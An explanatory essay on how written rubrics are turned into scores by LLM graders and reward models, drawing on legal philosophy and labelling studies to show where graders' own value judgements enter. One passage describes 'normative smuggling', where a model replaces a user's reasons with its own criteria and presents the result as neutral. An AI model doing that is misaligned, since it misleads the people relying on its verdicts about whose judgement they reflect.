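# Normative judgement hidden in rubric-based scoring by AI graders and reward models

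## How a written rubric is turned into a score

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work, sometimes with points or weights. A response can meet each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Rubrics come from educational measurement, where they are used to make unspoken standards of quality explicit so that different markers can apply them in the same way (Chen, Han et al., 2026, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*). In the last few years, language models have taken over much of the marking. A grader, which researchers often call an "LLM judge", is a language model that reads a rubric and a response and returns a score or verdict. A reward model scores responses to provide the training signal for another model, and it may or may not read a rubric.

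A criterion such as "appropriate tone" requires the grader to judge what counts as appropriate, and the score doesn't show that judgement. Rubrics are attractive because they look like rules, which makes the resulting scores look like measurements. How much of a score reflects the grader's own judgement depends on how the score is produced.

Grading student work is the oldest use of rubrics. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a software framework for rubric grading and tests it on college chemistry exams, where human markers had graded 1,240 long answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Google's Gemini-3-Flash matched the human verdict on 78.0% of the 819 decisions held back for testing, and on 80.7% when its prompt included five marked examples. In medicine, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examines the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results. OpenAI's GPT-4.1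 checked 3,474 of these summaries against 41,180 criteria, with a separate request for each criterion. Some criteria describe content that a good answer contains, and others describe content that it avoids.

Content moderation has the same structure, with a platform's written policy in place of the rubric and a user's post in place of the answer. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related setup, in which a panel of language models judged compliance with written principles in 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

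Rubrics are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each a number, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, but it usually can't check medical advice, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a grader with a rubric instead.

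### One answer, four criteria

Suppose a patient asks a health chatbot, "Splitting headache after last night. How much paracetamol can I take today?" The chatbot's 163-word answer gives the adult maximum of four grams in 24 hours, explains how to space the tablets, and adds that it might be worth drinking less next time. The rubric has four criteria: "states the maximum daily dose", "at most 150 words", "appropriate tone" and "does not moralise". Anyone can check the first two without deciding what is good, but judging the last two requires a view of what is acceptable between a chatbot and a patient with a hangover.

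Rubrics can be written by people or by language models. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion has a text, a number of points (negative for errors and dangers) and a label for one of five qualities, such as accuracy or communication, according to Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), who adapted part of the benchmark for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write their rubrics from reference answers, with 7 to 20 criteria per question. One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the criterion, worth five points, requires a clear recommendation of about 150 because a rapid full correction is risky. That caution is a value judgement of a sort, but it comes from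 the rubric and its sources, and the grader only has to look for the number.

Next, the grader reads a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a separate call to the model for each criterion, so that a good impression on one point does not affect the verdict on another. With three graders and four criteria, this makes twelve calls. Each prompt contains the conversation, the response, the criterion and general instructions. HealthBench's instructions, which Hisada and colleagues reproduce, explain how to read certain criteria. A criterion with several parts is met only if the response meets all of them, but if a criterion lists examples after "such as" or "including", the response need not contain every one.

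The grader then looks for evidence in the response and writes a short explanation and a verdict. For the patient's answer, it would cite the sentence with the four grams and return "met". For the length, it would have to count and find that 163 is more than 150. Under HealthBench's instructions, the verdict is either true or false. Rao and Callison-Burch add a third option, "cannot assess", for responses that hold too little information. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains research assistants, the grader gives 0, 0.5 or 1, so it can mark a criterion as partly met.

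Some HealthBench criteria describe something bad, such as a failure to send an unconscious person to hospital, and carry negative points. The instructions tell the grader to report whether such a criterion is met, "and not whether the response is good or not". Describing the response without evaluating it works well enough for the unconscious patient. It is hard to see how a grader could fully do this for "does not moralise", because calling a remark moralising implies some fault in it. Chen and colleagues call criteria "atomic" when the evaluator can answer them with "whether" rather than "how much". "Appropriate tone" is phrased like an atomic criterion, but to answer yes or no, the grader must decide how much brusqueness or warmth is too much.

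### From verdicts to a number

The last step is to combine the verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues define the reward for a response as a weighted share of the criteria that it meets:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$. The term $c_j(x,\hat{y})$ is 1 if the grader finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria does not count for more in training than one with seven. The researchers chose a weight by hand for each type of criterion: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for a "pitfall" that the response avoids.

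Two owners of the same rubric might weight it differently when scoring the patient's answer. A pharmacist cares most about the dose and uses weights A. A clinic has found that patients who feel scolded stop asking questions, so it uses weights B. The grader finds the tone friendly enough but considers the remark about drinking moralising.

| Criterion | Verdict | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|
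| States the maximum daily dose | met | 5 | 2 |
| At most 150 words | not met | 1 | 1 |
| Appropriate tone | met | 2 | 3 |
| Does not moralise | not met | 2 | 4 |
| Score | | 7/10 = 0.70 | 5/10 = 0.50 |

The verdicts are identical in both columns. If a second grader takes the remark about drinking as ordinary medical advice, which it could well be, the score rises to 0.90 under either set of weights. If a third grader finds both the remark moralising and the tone condescending, the score falls to 0.50 under A and 0.20 under B. No grader has misread the dose or miscounted the words. The weights therefore reflect what the rubric's owner cares about and also determine how far the grader's discretion can move the score, which is 0.40 for the pharmacist and 0.70 for the clinic.

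Wording a criterion positively or negatively also affects the score. Gunjal and colleagues word their pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns points for avoiding the fault. HealthBench subtracts points for faults, divides the total by the largest possible sum of positive points, and clips the average over all cases to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the pharmacist writes "moralises, −2" instead of "does not moralise, 2", and the grader's opinion of the answer stays the same. The answer now earns 5 + 2 − 2 = 5 points out of a possible 8, so its score falls from 0.70 to 0.63. For the clinic, the same change lowers the score from 0.50 to 1/6, about 0.17.

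Gunjal and colleagues also tried a second way of combining criteria, in which no one adds anything up. The grader receives the whole rubric at once, with the importance labels, and returns one overall score:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,\hat{y}) = f_\phi\big(x,\hat{y},\{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\big)$$

Each $d_j$ is the text of one criterion, and $f_\phi$ is the grader. The prompt tells the grader to consider all the criteria "holistically" and give a rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. For the paracetamol answer, the grader might return a 7. Nobody can tell from the 7 whether the grader deducted more for length than for moralising, or whether it counted the moralising at all.

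The single overall score worked better in training than the weighted sum. Models trained on it made relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over models whose grader had no rubric. The weighted sum offered more control, but the researchers found that fixed weights could be brittle. The HealthBench figure calls for some caution because the same small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, gave the rewards in training and graded the test answers. Part of the gain may come from a closer fit to what that grader scores highly. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed answers.

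In the same experiments, a model trained with the importance labels scored 37.2% on a subset of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, and one trained without them scored 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues call the difference minimal. One possible reason the labels mattered so little is that the grader already ranked the criteria by importance and made little use of the labels, though the experiment was not designed to show this.

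### Scorers with and without a rubric

The graders described so far are given the rubric when they score. Two other kinds of scorer are common in training, and neither needs to be given any criteria when scoring.

The older kind is a reward model trained on preferences. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, typically tens of thousands of times, and the model learns to give the favoured responses higher scores. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score without reasons. If the people who compared answers about painkillers disliked being lectured, the model may have learned to score moralising answers lower, but it contains no written criterion such as "does not moralise", with a weight that someone could inspect. Gunjal and colleagues note that such models are known to pick up on superficial features like length and formatting, and on the labellers' biases.

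An intermediate method is to train a reward model on labels produced by a grader that reads the rubric. An early example is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which uses sixteen written principles about harmlessness in two stages. In the critique stage, a model answers a prompt that invites harm, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its own answer using a randomly drawn principle, rewrites the answer, and repeats the process with further principles. The researchers train a model on the rewritten answers. In the preference stage, that model writes two responses to each prompt, and a separate model picks one according to a principle, for example the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

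These choices became training data: 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, all labelled by a model, together with 135,296 for helpfulness, labelled by people. From the mixture Bai and colleagues trained a preference model, and its scores served as the reward. They describe the procedure as one that distils "LM interpretations of a set of principles" into the preference model, which is an exact way to put it. What goes in is the labelling model's idea of a wise and polite person. Once training is over, the principles themselves are no longer needed for scoring. (A constitution in this sense is a close cousin of a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat the two as the same object at different levels of generality, the constitution for all prompts and the rubric for one.)

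More recent systems make this division less clear. The reward model in *OpenRubrics* (2025) reads a rubric that another model generated for the prompt, then predicts which of two responses people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models apply a rubric to sample responses and takes the median of their marks for each criterion. A smaller model learns to reproduce these medians and then scores responses in training. The medians can be checked against the facts for a criterion such as "at most 150 words", but for "appropriate tone" the median is itself the only standard of correctness.

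### Where a value judgement can enter

The scorer's own values can affect the score in four ways: through how it reads a criterion, how it judges the case, how it combines the criteria, and what preferences it learned before the run began.

A grader applying the criterion "does not moralise" has to decide whether it forbids any comment on how the patient lives or only reproachful ones. In an example from He and colleagues, a model may take the rule "minimize harm" to cover only physical harm or emotional and reputational harm too, and may switch between the two readings unpredictably. Medical rubrics contain many such phrases. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites "appropriately recommends urgent care" as a criterion that stays underspecified until another judge decides whether a response satisfies it.

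Even when a criterion's meaning is settled, it can be hard to tell whether a response meets it. If only reproach counts, for example, a grader must still decide whether "it might be worth drinking less next time" is a reproach. Hisada and colleagues had pairs of physicians judge independently whether a response met each of 911 criteria, and the two agreed on 75.6% of them. Differences in values cannot explain all of the disagreement, since physicians also overlook things, and the researchers' automated grader reversed 7.3% of its own verdicts when it graded the same material again. The differences between types of criteria are more informative. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two graders mark the same research reports, the graders disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15% of those about enumeration or depth. These figures are rough because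 the criteria were sorted by keyword.

Combining verdicts on separate criteria into one score requires value judgements, even when the verdicts themselves are beyond dispute. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers to a travel question. One names two options and their cost, and the other picks a single option in a dozen words or fewer. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another, and the rubric permits both sets. When the weights are explicit, readers can at least see how the criteria were balanced. In the chemistry exams, the weights were missing from the data, but Rao and Callison-Burch could infer them from the markers' total scores; for three of the four questions, a weighted sum fitted the totals almost perfectly. A single overall rating of one answer does not provide enough information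 to infer the weights.

Learned preferences are the hardest of the four to detect, because they need not be tied to any criterion. A reward model without a rubric scores almost entirely by them. Graders have them too. On a set of 100 chatbot conversations, Gemini-3-Flash scored responses 0.17 higher on average than the reference labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to the leniency that other researchers had already found in such graders. A grader that tends to favour cautious health advice might pass the remark about drinking without deciding what "moralise" means, and its explanation would still quote the response and name the criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch require an explanation with every verdict, but warn that it is a rationalisation after the fact and cannot replace human review.

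## Applying a rule, judging a case and judging the rule

A grader's "met" or "not met" may reflect one or more of three acts. Applying the rule means deciding whether the answer meets the criterion, regardless of whether the answer or the criterion is good. Judging the case means deciding whether the answer is good by standards outside the criterion. Judging the rule means deciding whether the criterion is a good one to have.

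These acts are easy to tell apart when the rule is a word limit. The paracetamol answer has 163 words and the limit is 150, so it fails. A grader might think the answer is excellent, since some of those words explain how to space the tablets, and it might think 150 words is a foolish limit for dosing advice, but neither opinion changes the count. If the grader returns "met", it may have miscounted, gone easy on an answer it liked, or declined to enforce a limit it considers foolish. Under the pharmacist's weights, the score rises from 0.70 to 0.80 in each case. A word counter would prevent a miscount, but it might not help when the grader objects to the limit, because that grader may already have counted correctly.

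With "does not moralise", the acts are much harder to keep apart.

| | "At most 150 words" | "Does not moralise" |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the rule | 163 words is over the limit | The remark about drinking does, or doesn't, count as moralising |
| Judging the case | The extra words help the patient | The remark is sound advice, or it is out of place |
| Judging the rule | The limit is too tight for dosing advice | Health chatbots should, or shouldn't, keep quiet about drinking |

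A grader that judges the remark about drinking to be sensible will be less likely to describe it with such a critical word. Its opinion of the case then decides whether the rule applies.

### Reporting a rule without endorsing it

People often say what a rule requires without agreeing with the rule. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called such remarks detached statements, and *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) quotes two of his examples. In the first, an Orthodox Jew who knows little Rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in it, what he should do. The friend tells him what the law requires, and both know that this isn't what the friend thinks the man really ought to do. In the second, Raz, who eats meat and sees nothing wrong with the dish, tells a vegetarian friend at a dinner party, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." He is saying what follows from his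 friend's principles.

The same words from a fellow vegetarian would be a committed statement, because the speaker would accept the norm as binding. Carpentier (2023), in *Legal Statements*, distinguishes both from external statements, which describe the people who follow a rule. All three kinds of statement can arise with the clinic's rubric. "This answer moralises, and no health chatbot should" is committed. "By the clinic's standard, this answer should lose the points" is detached. "The clinic's staff usually mark down remarks about drinking" is external, and it could be true even if the staff were misapplying their own rubric.

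Raz's distinction explains how a grader could report a normative result without making its own normative judgement. It would adopt the clinic's point of view while grading, as a lawyer adopts the law's when telling a client what the law requires. Its own opinion of the answer could even differ from the clinic's. According to Carpentier, Raz thought that someone who calls a norm legally valid but morally invalid makes two statements, a detached one about the law and a committed one about morality. A grader could likewise write that the answer fails by the clinic's standard and add that the advice seems sound. Only the first statement should count towards the score.

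Philosophers disagree about what kind of statement this is. McBride analyses it as a conditional. Let $I$ stand for "the clinic intends to follow its rubric", $F$ for "the clinic fails the answer on this criterion" and $O$ for "ought". The "ought" can go in two places:

$$I \rightarrow O(F) \qquad \text{or} \qquad O(I \rightarrow F)$$

On the left-hand reading, the clinic's intention to follow the rubric would be enough to make failing the answer right. McBride rejects this because nobody can create a duty merely by intending something. The right-hand reading only rules out intending to follow the rubric while passing the answer, so the clinic can comply by failing the answer or by giving up the criterion. McBride's extreme example is the requirement that you murder several people if you intend to be a serial killer. The norm against murder takes precedence, so the way to comply is to drop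 the intention. Similarly, a correct report of what a rubric requires doesn't settle whether anyone should use it.

Raz denied that detached statements are conditionals, and *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* objects that his examples aren't normative statements. The dispute matters little for grading, because on each view a speaker can say what a rule requires without agreeing with it.

How the speaker finds out what the rule requires matters more. McBride grants that this may take difficult interpretation, which may itself involve moral judgement. The Catholic friend has a large body of religious law and commentary to consult. A grader that has to report the clinic's standard of "appropriate tone" has only those two words. If it can't find out what the clinic thinks, it has to guess, and it will probably use its own idea of a good tone while reporting it as the clinic's standard.

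### From the rule to the result

Lawyers have a standard procedure for getting from a rule to a result, which German lawyers call subsumption. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, a benchmark that tests language models on German legal cases, describe four steps. For the remark about drinking, they could look like this:

1. *Obersatz*, the rule to examine: an answer fails this criterion if it moralises.
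2. *Definition*, the meaning of the rule's terms: to moralise is to reproach people for how they live.
3. *Subsumtion*, the application to the facts: "it might be worth drinking less next time" makes a suggestion and blames nobody.
4. *Ergebnis*, the result: the answer does not moralise, so it meets the criterion.

If the definition is instead "to comment, unasked, on how people live", the same remark fails. Only the definition and its application have changed. A German court can look for definitions in statutes, earlier judgments and commentaries. The clinic's rubric contains no definitions, so the grader has to supply one.

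Nagl and colleagues warn that fluent writing can conceal a missing application step in a legal answer. A grader's explanation can similarly omit the definition. For example, "The response comments on the patient's drinking, so it moralises" gives a fact and a result but doesn't define moralising, so the reader has to work out which definition would connect them.

Adding definitions to the rubric solves part of the problem. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguity from vagueness in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, whereas a vague term, such as "tall", has one meaning with unclear boundaries. The clinic removes an ambiguity by choosing between the two definitions of "moralise", but "reproach" is still vague, because "You may want to think about how much you drink" might or might not count as reproach.

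German law students learn to write in the four steps, and their examiners grade them on it, but the examiners still disagree widely. Nagl and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of the marks were within one point of the answer's mean. Because these marks were for whole exam answers, some of the spread must come from how graders weighed strengths against weaknesses rather than from disagreement about definitions.

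### Core cases, doubtful cases and purposes

*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the classic account of where subsumption stops. Hart imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. He argues that general words must have a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with them. Around the core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Hart later called this feature of rules their open texture.

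Deduction can't settle a case in the penumbra, such as whether a toy car is a vehicle. It gives a result only after someone has decided that question. Facts don't come already classified, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether the words cover them. Hart doesn't think such decisions are arbitrary. They seem to be better or worse according to some idea of what the law ought to be, though he notes how easily people move from this to the claim that the idea must be a moral one.

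For the clinic's rubric, "you brought this on yourself" is a core case of moralising, and the remark about drinking is in the penumbra. If Hart is right, the grader needs its own judgement only for the doubtful cases. It can also go wrong in those cases by being too literal. Hart describes formalism in judges as reading a general term without regard for social values and consequences. A grader would do this if it failed every answer that mentioned alcohol, including one that asked how much the patient had drunk in order to suggest a safe dose.

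Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued that even the core cases involve judgement. He thought they look easy because everyone already sees what the rule is for. A noisy car has to stay out of the park whether the rule is meant to preserve quiet or to protect people out for a stroll, so nobody needs to think about the rule's purpose. He then asked about a Second World War truck in perfect working order that some local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, yet it's far from obvious that the rule should keep it out.

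Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who has fallen asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but isn't yet asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who frees the passenger and fines the other man has been unfaithful to the law. His argument implies that the judge has not, even though only the passenger was asleep.

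Fuller's argument suggests testing a criterion by listing its plausible purposes and checking whether they lead to the same verdict. "You brought this on yourself" fails whether the clinic wants to spare patients' feelings or to keep answers limited to the question asked. The two purposes lead to different verdicts on the remark about drinking, which is gentle enough to spare most people's feelings but is about something the patient didn't ask. To grade that remark, the grader needs to know which purpose the clinic has.

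A grader can use the clinic's purpose to interpret a criterion without endorsing that purpose, and so still make only a detached statement. This is difficult when the rubric gives no purpose. The obvious approach is to assume the purpose that makes most sense of the criterion, but deciding what makes sense is already close to judging the rule. If Fuller is right, this can affect easy cases too, although the grader is unlikely to detect it there.

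Numerical limits are the hardest cases for Fuller. Suppose the clinic set its 150-word limit to make answers easy to read on a phone. A clear answer of 163 words serves that purpose better than a dense one of 149. A grader that passed the longer answer and failed the shorter one would be treating the limit as Fuller's judge treats the word "sleep". Many rubric owners would call that a mistake. They chose a number so that the grader wouldn't have to think about readability, and they accept a few silly verdicts so that they can predict how answers will be graded.

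### Whether thick terms come apart

"Moralise" is difficult partly because, like "rude", "cruel" and "selfish", it describes and evaluates at once. Bernard Williams called such concepts thick, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "wrong". Pekka Väyrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the difference with "selfish". The word normally implies that an act is bad, but a bad act is selfish only if the person put their own interests first to some degree.

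If the descriptive part of a thick term can be separated from the evaluative part, a grader could check the description and leave the evaluation to the rubric's owner. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that, for some thick terms, the description is enough to establish the evaluation. She thought that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect must accept that it is rude. If she is right, a grader could establish the facts about offence, and the verdict would follow from the meaning of "rude".

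R. M. Hare objected that inferences of the same form give unacceptable results with racial slurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with "lewd". If every overt sexual display were lewd, and everything lewd were bad, anyone who noticed such a display would have to condemn it. But people who reject the sexual morality behind the word can notice the display without condemning it. Likewise, someone who thinks doctors should talk about drinking can agree that the answer comments on the patient's habits and still deny that this is a fault. A defender of Foot could reply that a dried plum is a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. But this reply helps the grader only if "moralising" applies whether or not the comment was bad, which is the point in dispute.

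Hare held that people can separate the description in a thick term from the evaluation, at least in principle. Later separabilists include Simon Blackburn, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka. Williams and Hilary Putnam thought that the two form a single whole that no analysis can divide. Their side often relies on an argument by John McDowell about an outsider who can't enter into a community's moral outlook, even in imagination. McDowell thought that this outsider couldn't apply one of the community's thick terms correctly to new cases if given only a neutral description of the cases in which the community uses it.

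The criterion "appropriate tone" is a test case for both sides. "Appropriate" is almost a thin term, since it barely describes the tone. Anyone who starts to spell the criterion out will use thick terms, saying that the answer shouldn't be brusque, condescending or chummy. A separabilist would keep spelling it out until only description remained. The clinic might require one sentence of sympathy, no jokes, no comments on the patient's character and no commands except about the dose. It would decide once that it wants answers like this, and the grader would only have to check for the listed features.

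An inseparabilist would try the list on a different patient, such as one who writes in a panic after swallowing twenty tablets. An answer could satisfy every item on the list and still sound offhand. The clinic can add an item for emergencies, but then a bereaved parent writes in, and the list needs another. The people who extend the list know what to add because they already have an understanding of appropriate tone that didn't come from the list.

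This doesn't prove that a complete list is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that McDowell's argument does less damage to separabilists than many people think. The argument targets a stronger claim, Descriptive Equivalence, which separabilists can give up. It holds that every thick term has a purely descriptive counterpart covering exactly the same cases. Stephan Burton, for example, would analyse "selfish" as roughly "bad in a certain way in virtue of some particular instance of" putting oneself first. In this analysis, the evaluation and the description are separate, but the meaning of the word doesn't settle which instances are bad.

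Separability in Burton's sense wouldn't help the clinic much, because someone would still have to judge which brusque answers were bad. To take that judgement away from the grader, the clinic needs a descriptive substitute that gives the same verdicts as its staff. The substitute only has to work for the messages the chatbot receives, whereas the philosophers' version would have to work for every imaginable message. The clinic can check this by having staff judge new answers and comparing their verdicts with the checklist's.

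Detached grading may still be possible even if no checklist works. McDowell's outsider fails because he can't engage with the community's outlook, whereas Raz's Catholic expert understands an outlook he doesn't share. A grader that had seen enough of the clinic's past decisions might learn to judge tone as the staff do. This would be hard to verify, because a grader that followed its own taste would give the same verdicts wherever that taste agreed with the clinic's.

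### When an evaluation looks like a description

Bell (2024), in *'Just The Facts'*, uses the term "descriptive masquerade" for a thick concept passing as a purely descriptive one. The main example is obesity. The World Health Organization defines it as a body mass index of 30 or more, and doctors often use the word as a neutral description of a patient's body, but it also carries ideas of personal failure. Bell cites research in which doctors who specialised in managing obesity associated it with being lazy, worthless and stupid. Because the descriptive part is accurate, the concept seems useful, and people are less likely to notice or challenge the evaluation that comes with it.

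Bell sets aside the dispute over separability because the argument only requires that people use such concepts both to describe and to evaluate. The paper is mainly about evaluations that don't fit the facts, such as judging someone worthless for having a high body mass index. A clinic's objection to moralising may be entirely justified, but a grader can still hide the evaluation in the same way. "At most 150 words: not met" and "does not moralise: not met" look like the same kind of measurement when they appear together in a score sheet. Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply Bell's idea to language models, using "normative smuggling" for cases where a model replaces the user's reasons with its own criteria and presents the result as neutral.

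A descriptive criterion also depends on an evaluation, but its author made that evaluation before any grading began. A grader can check a 150-word limit by counting, but someone at the clinic had to decide that brevity was worth a point. If the clinic can replace "does not moralise" with a description that matches its verdicts, such as "makes no unrequested comment on the patient's habits", it can remove the hidden judgement from the grading. The clinic's own judgement remains, but it is now written down where patients and doctors can read and dispute it.

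If every such description gives the wrong verdict too often, someone has to judge the doubtful answers one at a time. The clinic can't remove that judgement, but it can declare it and decide who makes it. It could state the purpose of the criterion, include examples that its staff have already judged, and name a nurse to rule on answers that are still doubtful. It could also leave those answers to the grader, as long as the grader records with each verdict the definition it used.

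## How people label facts and how they label rule violations

If the clinic replaces "does not moralise" with a list of features to check for, it assumes that people who find those features in an answer would also say the answer breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested this assumption with simpler rules in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) and found that it often fails. This matters because developers use human labels to train and check graders, and people may label the same item differently depending on what they think they are deciding.

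### Two routes to a verdict

The researchers invented four codes, loosely based on real ones. Each code lists three features, and an item breaks the code if it has any of them.

| Code | Items | Features that break the code |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, for an office or school | Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meals, for a school | Photos of food | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
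| Pets, for an apartment building | Photos of dogs | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comments, for an online forum | Short posts | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The researchers avoided features that would require specialist knowledge or guessing someone's intentions. They also left "sexually provocative" out of the dress code. Some judgement remains, since people can disagree about what counts as a "large" dog.

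The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, a feature group said whether each of the three features was present. This group never saw the code. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a labeller marked any feature as present. In the normative condition, a rule group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified the verdict. Nobody worked in both groups for the same code.

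Suppose a photo shows a shaggy, fairly big dog with its mouth open. In the feature group, nine of the 20 people call it large, five say it isn't well groomed and two say it appears aggressive. Because some people tick more than one feature, twelve tick at least one, and the if-then rule gives a violation share of 12/20 = 0.60. In the rule group, eight of the 20 say the dog violates the code, a share of 0.40. A landlord who follows the majority would ban the dog based on the feature group's answers but admit it based on the rule group's. These numbers are made up, but a gap of 20 points is close to the average that Balagopalan and colleagues found for dogs.

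### How far the verdicts differ

The feature route produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The average absolute difference per item was about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and dogs.

These absolute differences exaggerate the disagreement, because two groups of 20 people will rarely split the same way. On an item that divides opinion evenly, two groups from the same population would differ by about 13 points on average by chance. Chance differences go in both directions and mostly cancel out over 2,000 items, so the directional gaps measure the disagreement better.

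People judging violations also reported 11 of the 12 features less often than people who were only describing the item. The difference therefore arises before anyone applies the if-then rule.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. At their 5% threshold, chance alone could account for the figure for comments. Of the four settings, the comments are the most like what a text grader reads, so there is little reason to expect gaps in rubric grading as large as those for meals.

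The gaps were mostly larger on contested items, those with at least 20% disagreement within the feature group. The share with a significant difference reached 63.3% among contested meals. Comments were again an exception, with a significant difference in 4.9% of the uncontested ones. The researchers had also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present. A random sample of dogs or meals would have fewer doubtful cases and would probably show a smaller gap.

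### Context, framing and order

Missing information about context can't explain the whole gap between the rule group and the feature group. Context could affect the labels, since an outfit might show "high skin exposure" for an office but not for a night out. The researchers therefore gave another group the list of features and the context, but no rule. For the dogs, they explained that the aim was to find animals that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". This group's verdicts still differed from the rule group's in all four settings. For meals and dogs, they didn't differ significantly from the original feature group's. For comments, the added context raised the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

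The researchers also tested whether the word "violation" might be a cause, since people often choose differently when the same options sound like losses rather than gains. Asking whether items complied with the code instead didn't change the verdicts significantly.

The order of the questions could also affect people's answers. Balagopalan and colleagues cite experiments in which people adjusted their view of the evidence to fit a verdict they were already forming. People in the rule group gave their verdict before their reasons, so they might have left out features that didn't fit it. But the verdicts were much the same when people assessed the features first. The researchers checked the effects of framing and order on only part of the data, so they could have missed a small effect.

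None of these checks accounts for how errors accumulate under the if-then rule, which gives each person in the feature group three chances to produce a violation. If each of three absent features gets a mistaken "yes" 10% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the rule yields a false violation in $1 - 0.9^3 = 27\%$ of cases. With ten features, the figure rises to 65%. Accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation, since people in the rule group also reported the individual features less often. They are still a reason for the clinic to be careful about replacing one vague criterion with a long checklist on which failing any single item fails the whole answer.

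### What classifiers learned from the labels

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained classifiers on each set of labels, using ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT for text, both small and old by today's standards. They tested each classifier on new items, treating the rule group's verdicts as correct. In all four settings, classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and more likely to report a violation where the rule group had found none. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that caused by corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, where results varied a good deal, training on the rule group's labels improved accuracy by 5.54%, compared with 2.12% from switching to a larger model.

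Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author, said in MIT News' *Study* that models trained on feature labels were "not even reproducing already-biased human judgments". The rule group's verdicts are the standard for both her remark and the accuracy figures. Classifiers trained on those verdicts would have looked too lenient if they had been measured against the feature group's labels. The experiment shows that training passes the difference between the groups' labels on to a model, but it can't show which group was right.

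### Caution or bias

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that the rule group gave items the benefit of the doubt. A labeller who wrongly finds a violation may harm the dog's owner, whereas calling a dog large by mistake only misdescribes it. Labellers who care about this will want to be surer before finding a violation.

Let $p$ be the labeller's confidence that the dog is large, $a$ the cost of wrongly finding a violation and $b$ the cost of missing a real one. Finding a violation has an expected cost of $(1-p)a$, and finding none has an expected cost of $pb$. The labeller should therefore find a violation only if

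$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The threshold is one half if both mistakes are equally bad, and two thirds if a wrongful finding is twice as bad as a missed violation. A labeller who is 60% sure would then call the dog large in the feature group but let it stay in the rule group. This explanation fits the larger gaps on contested items, where more people are near the threshold. It remains a hypothesis, since Balagopalan told MIT News that the team didn't explicitly test why the gap occurs.

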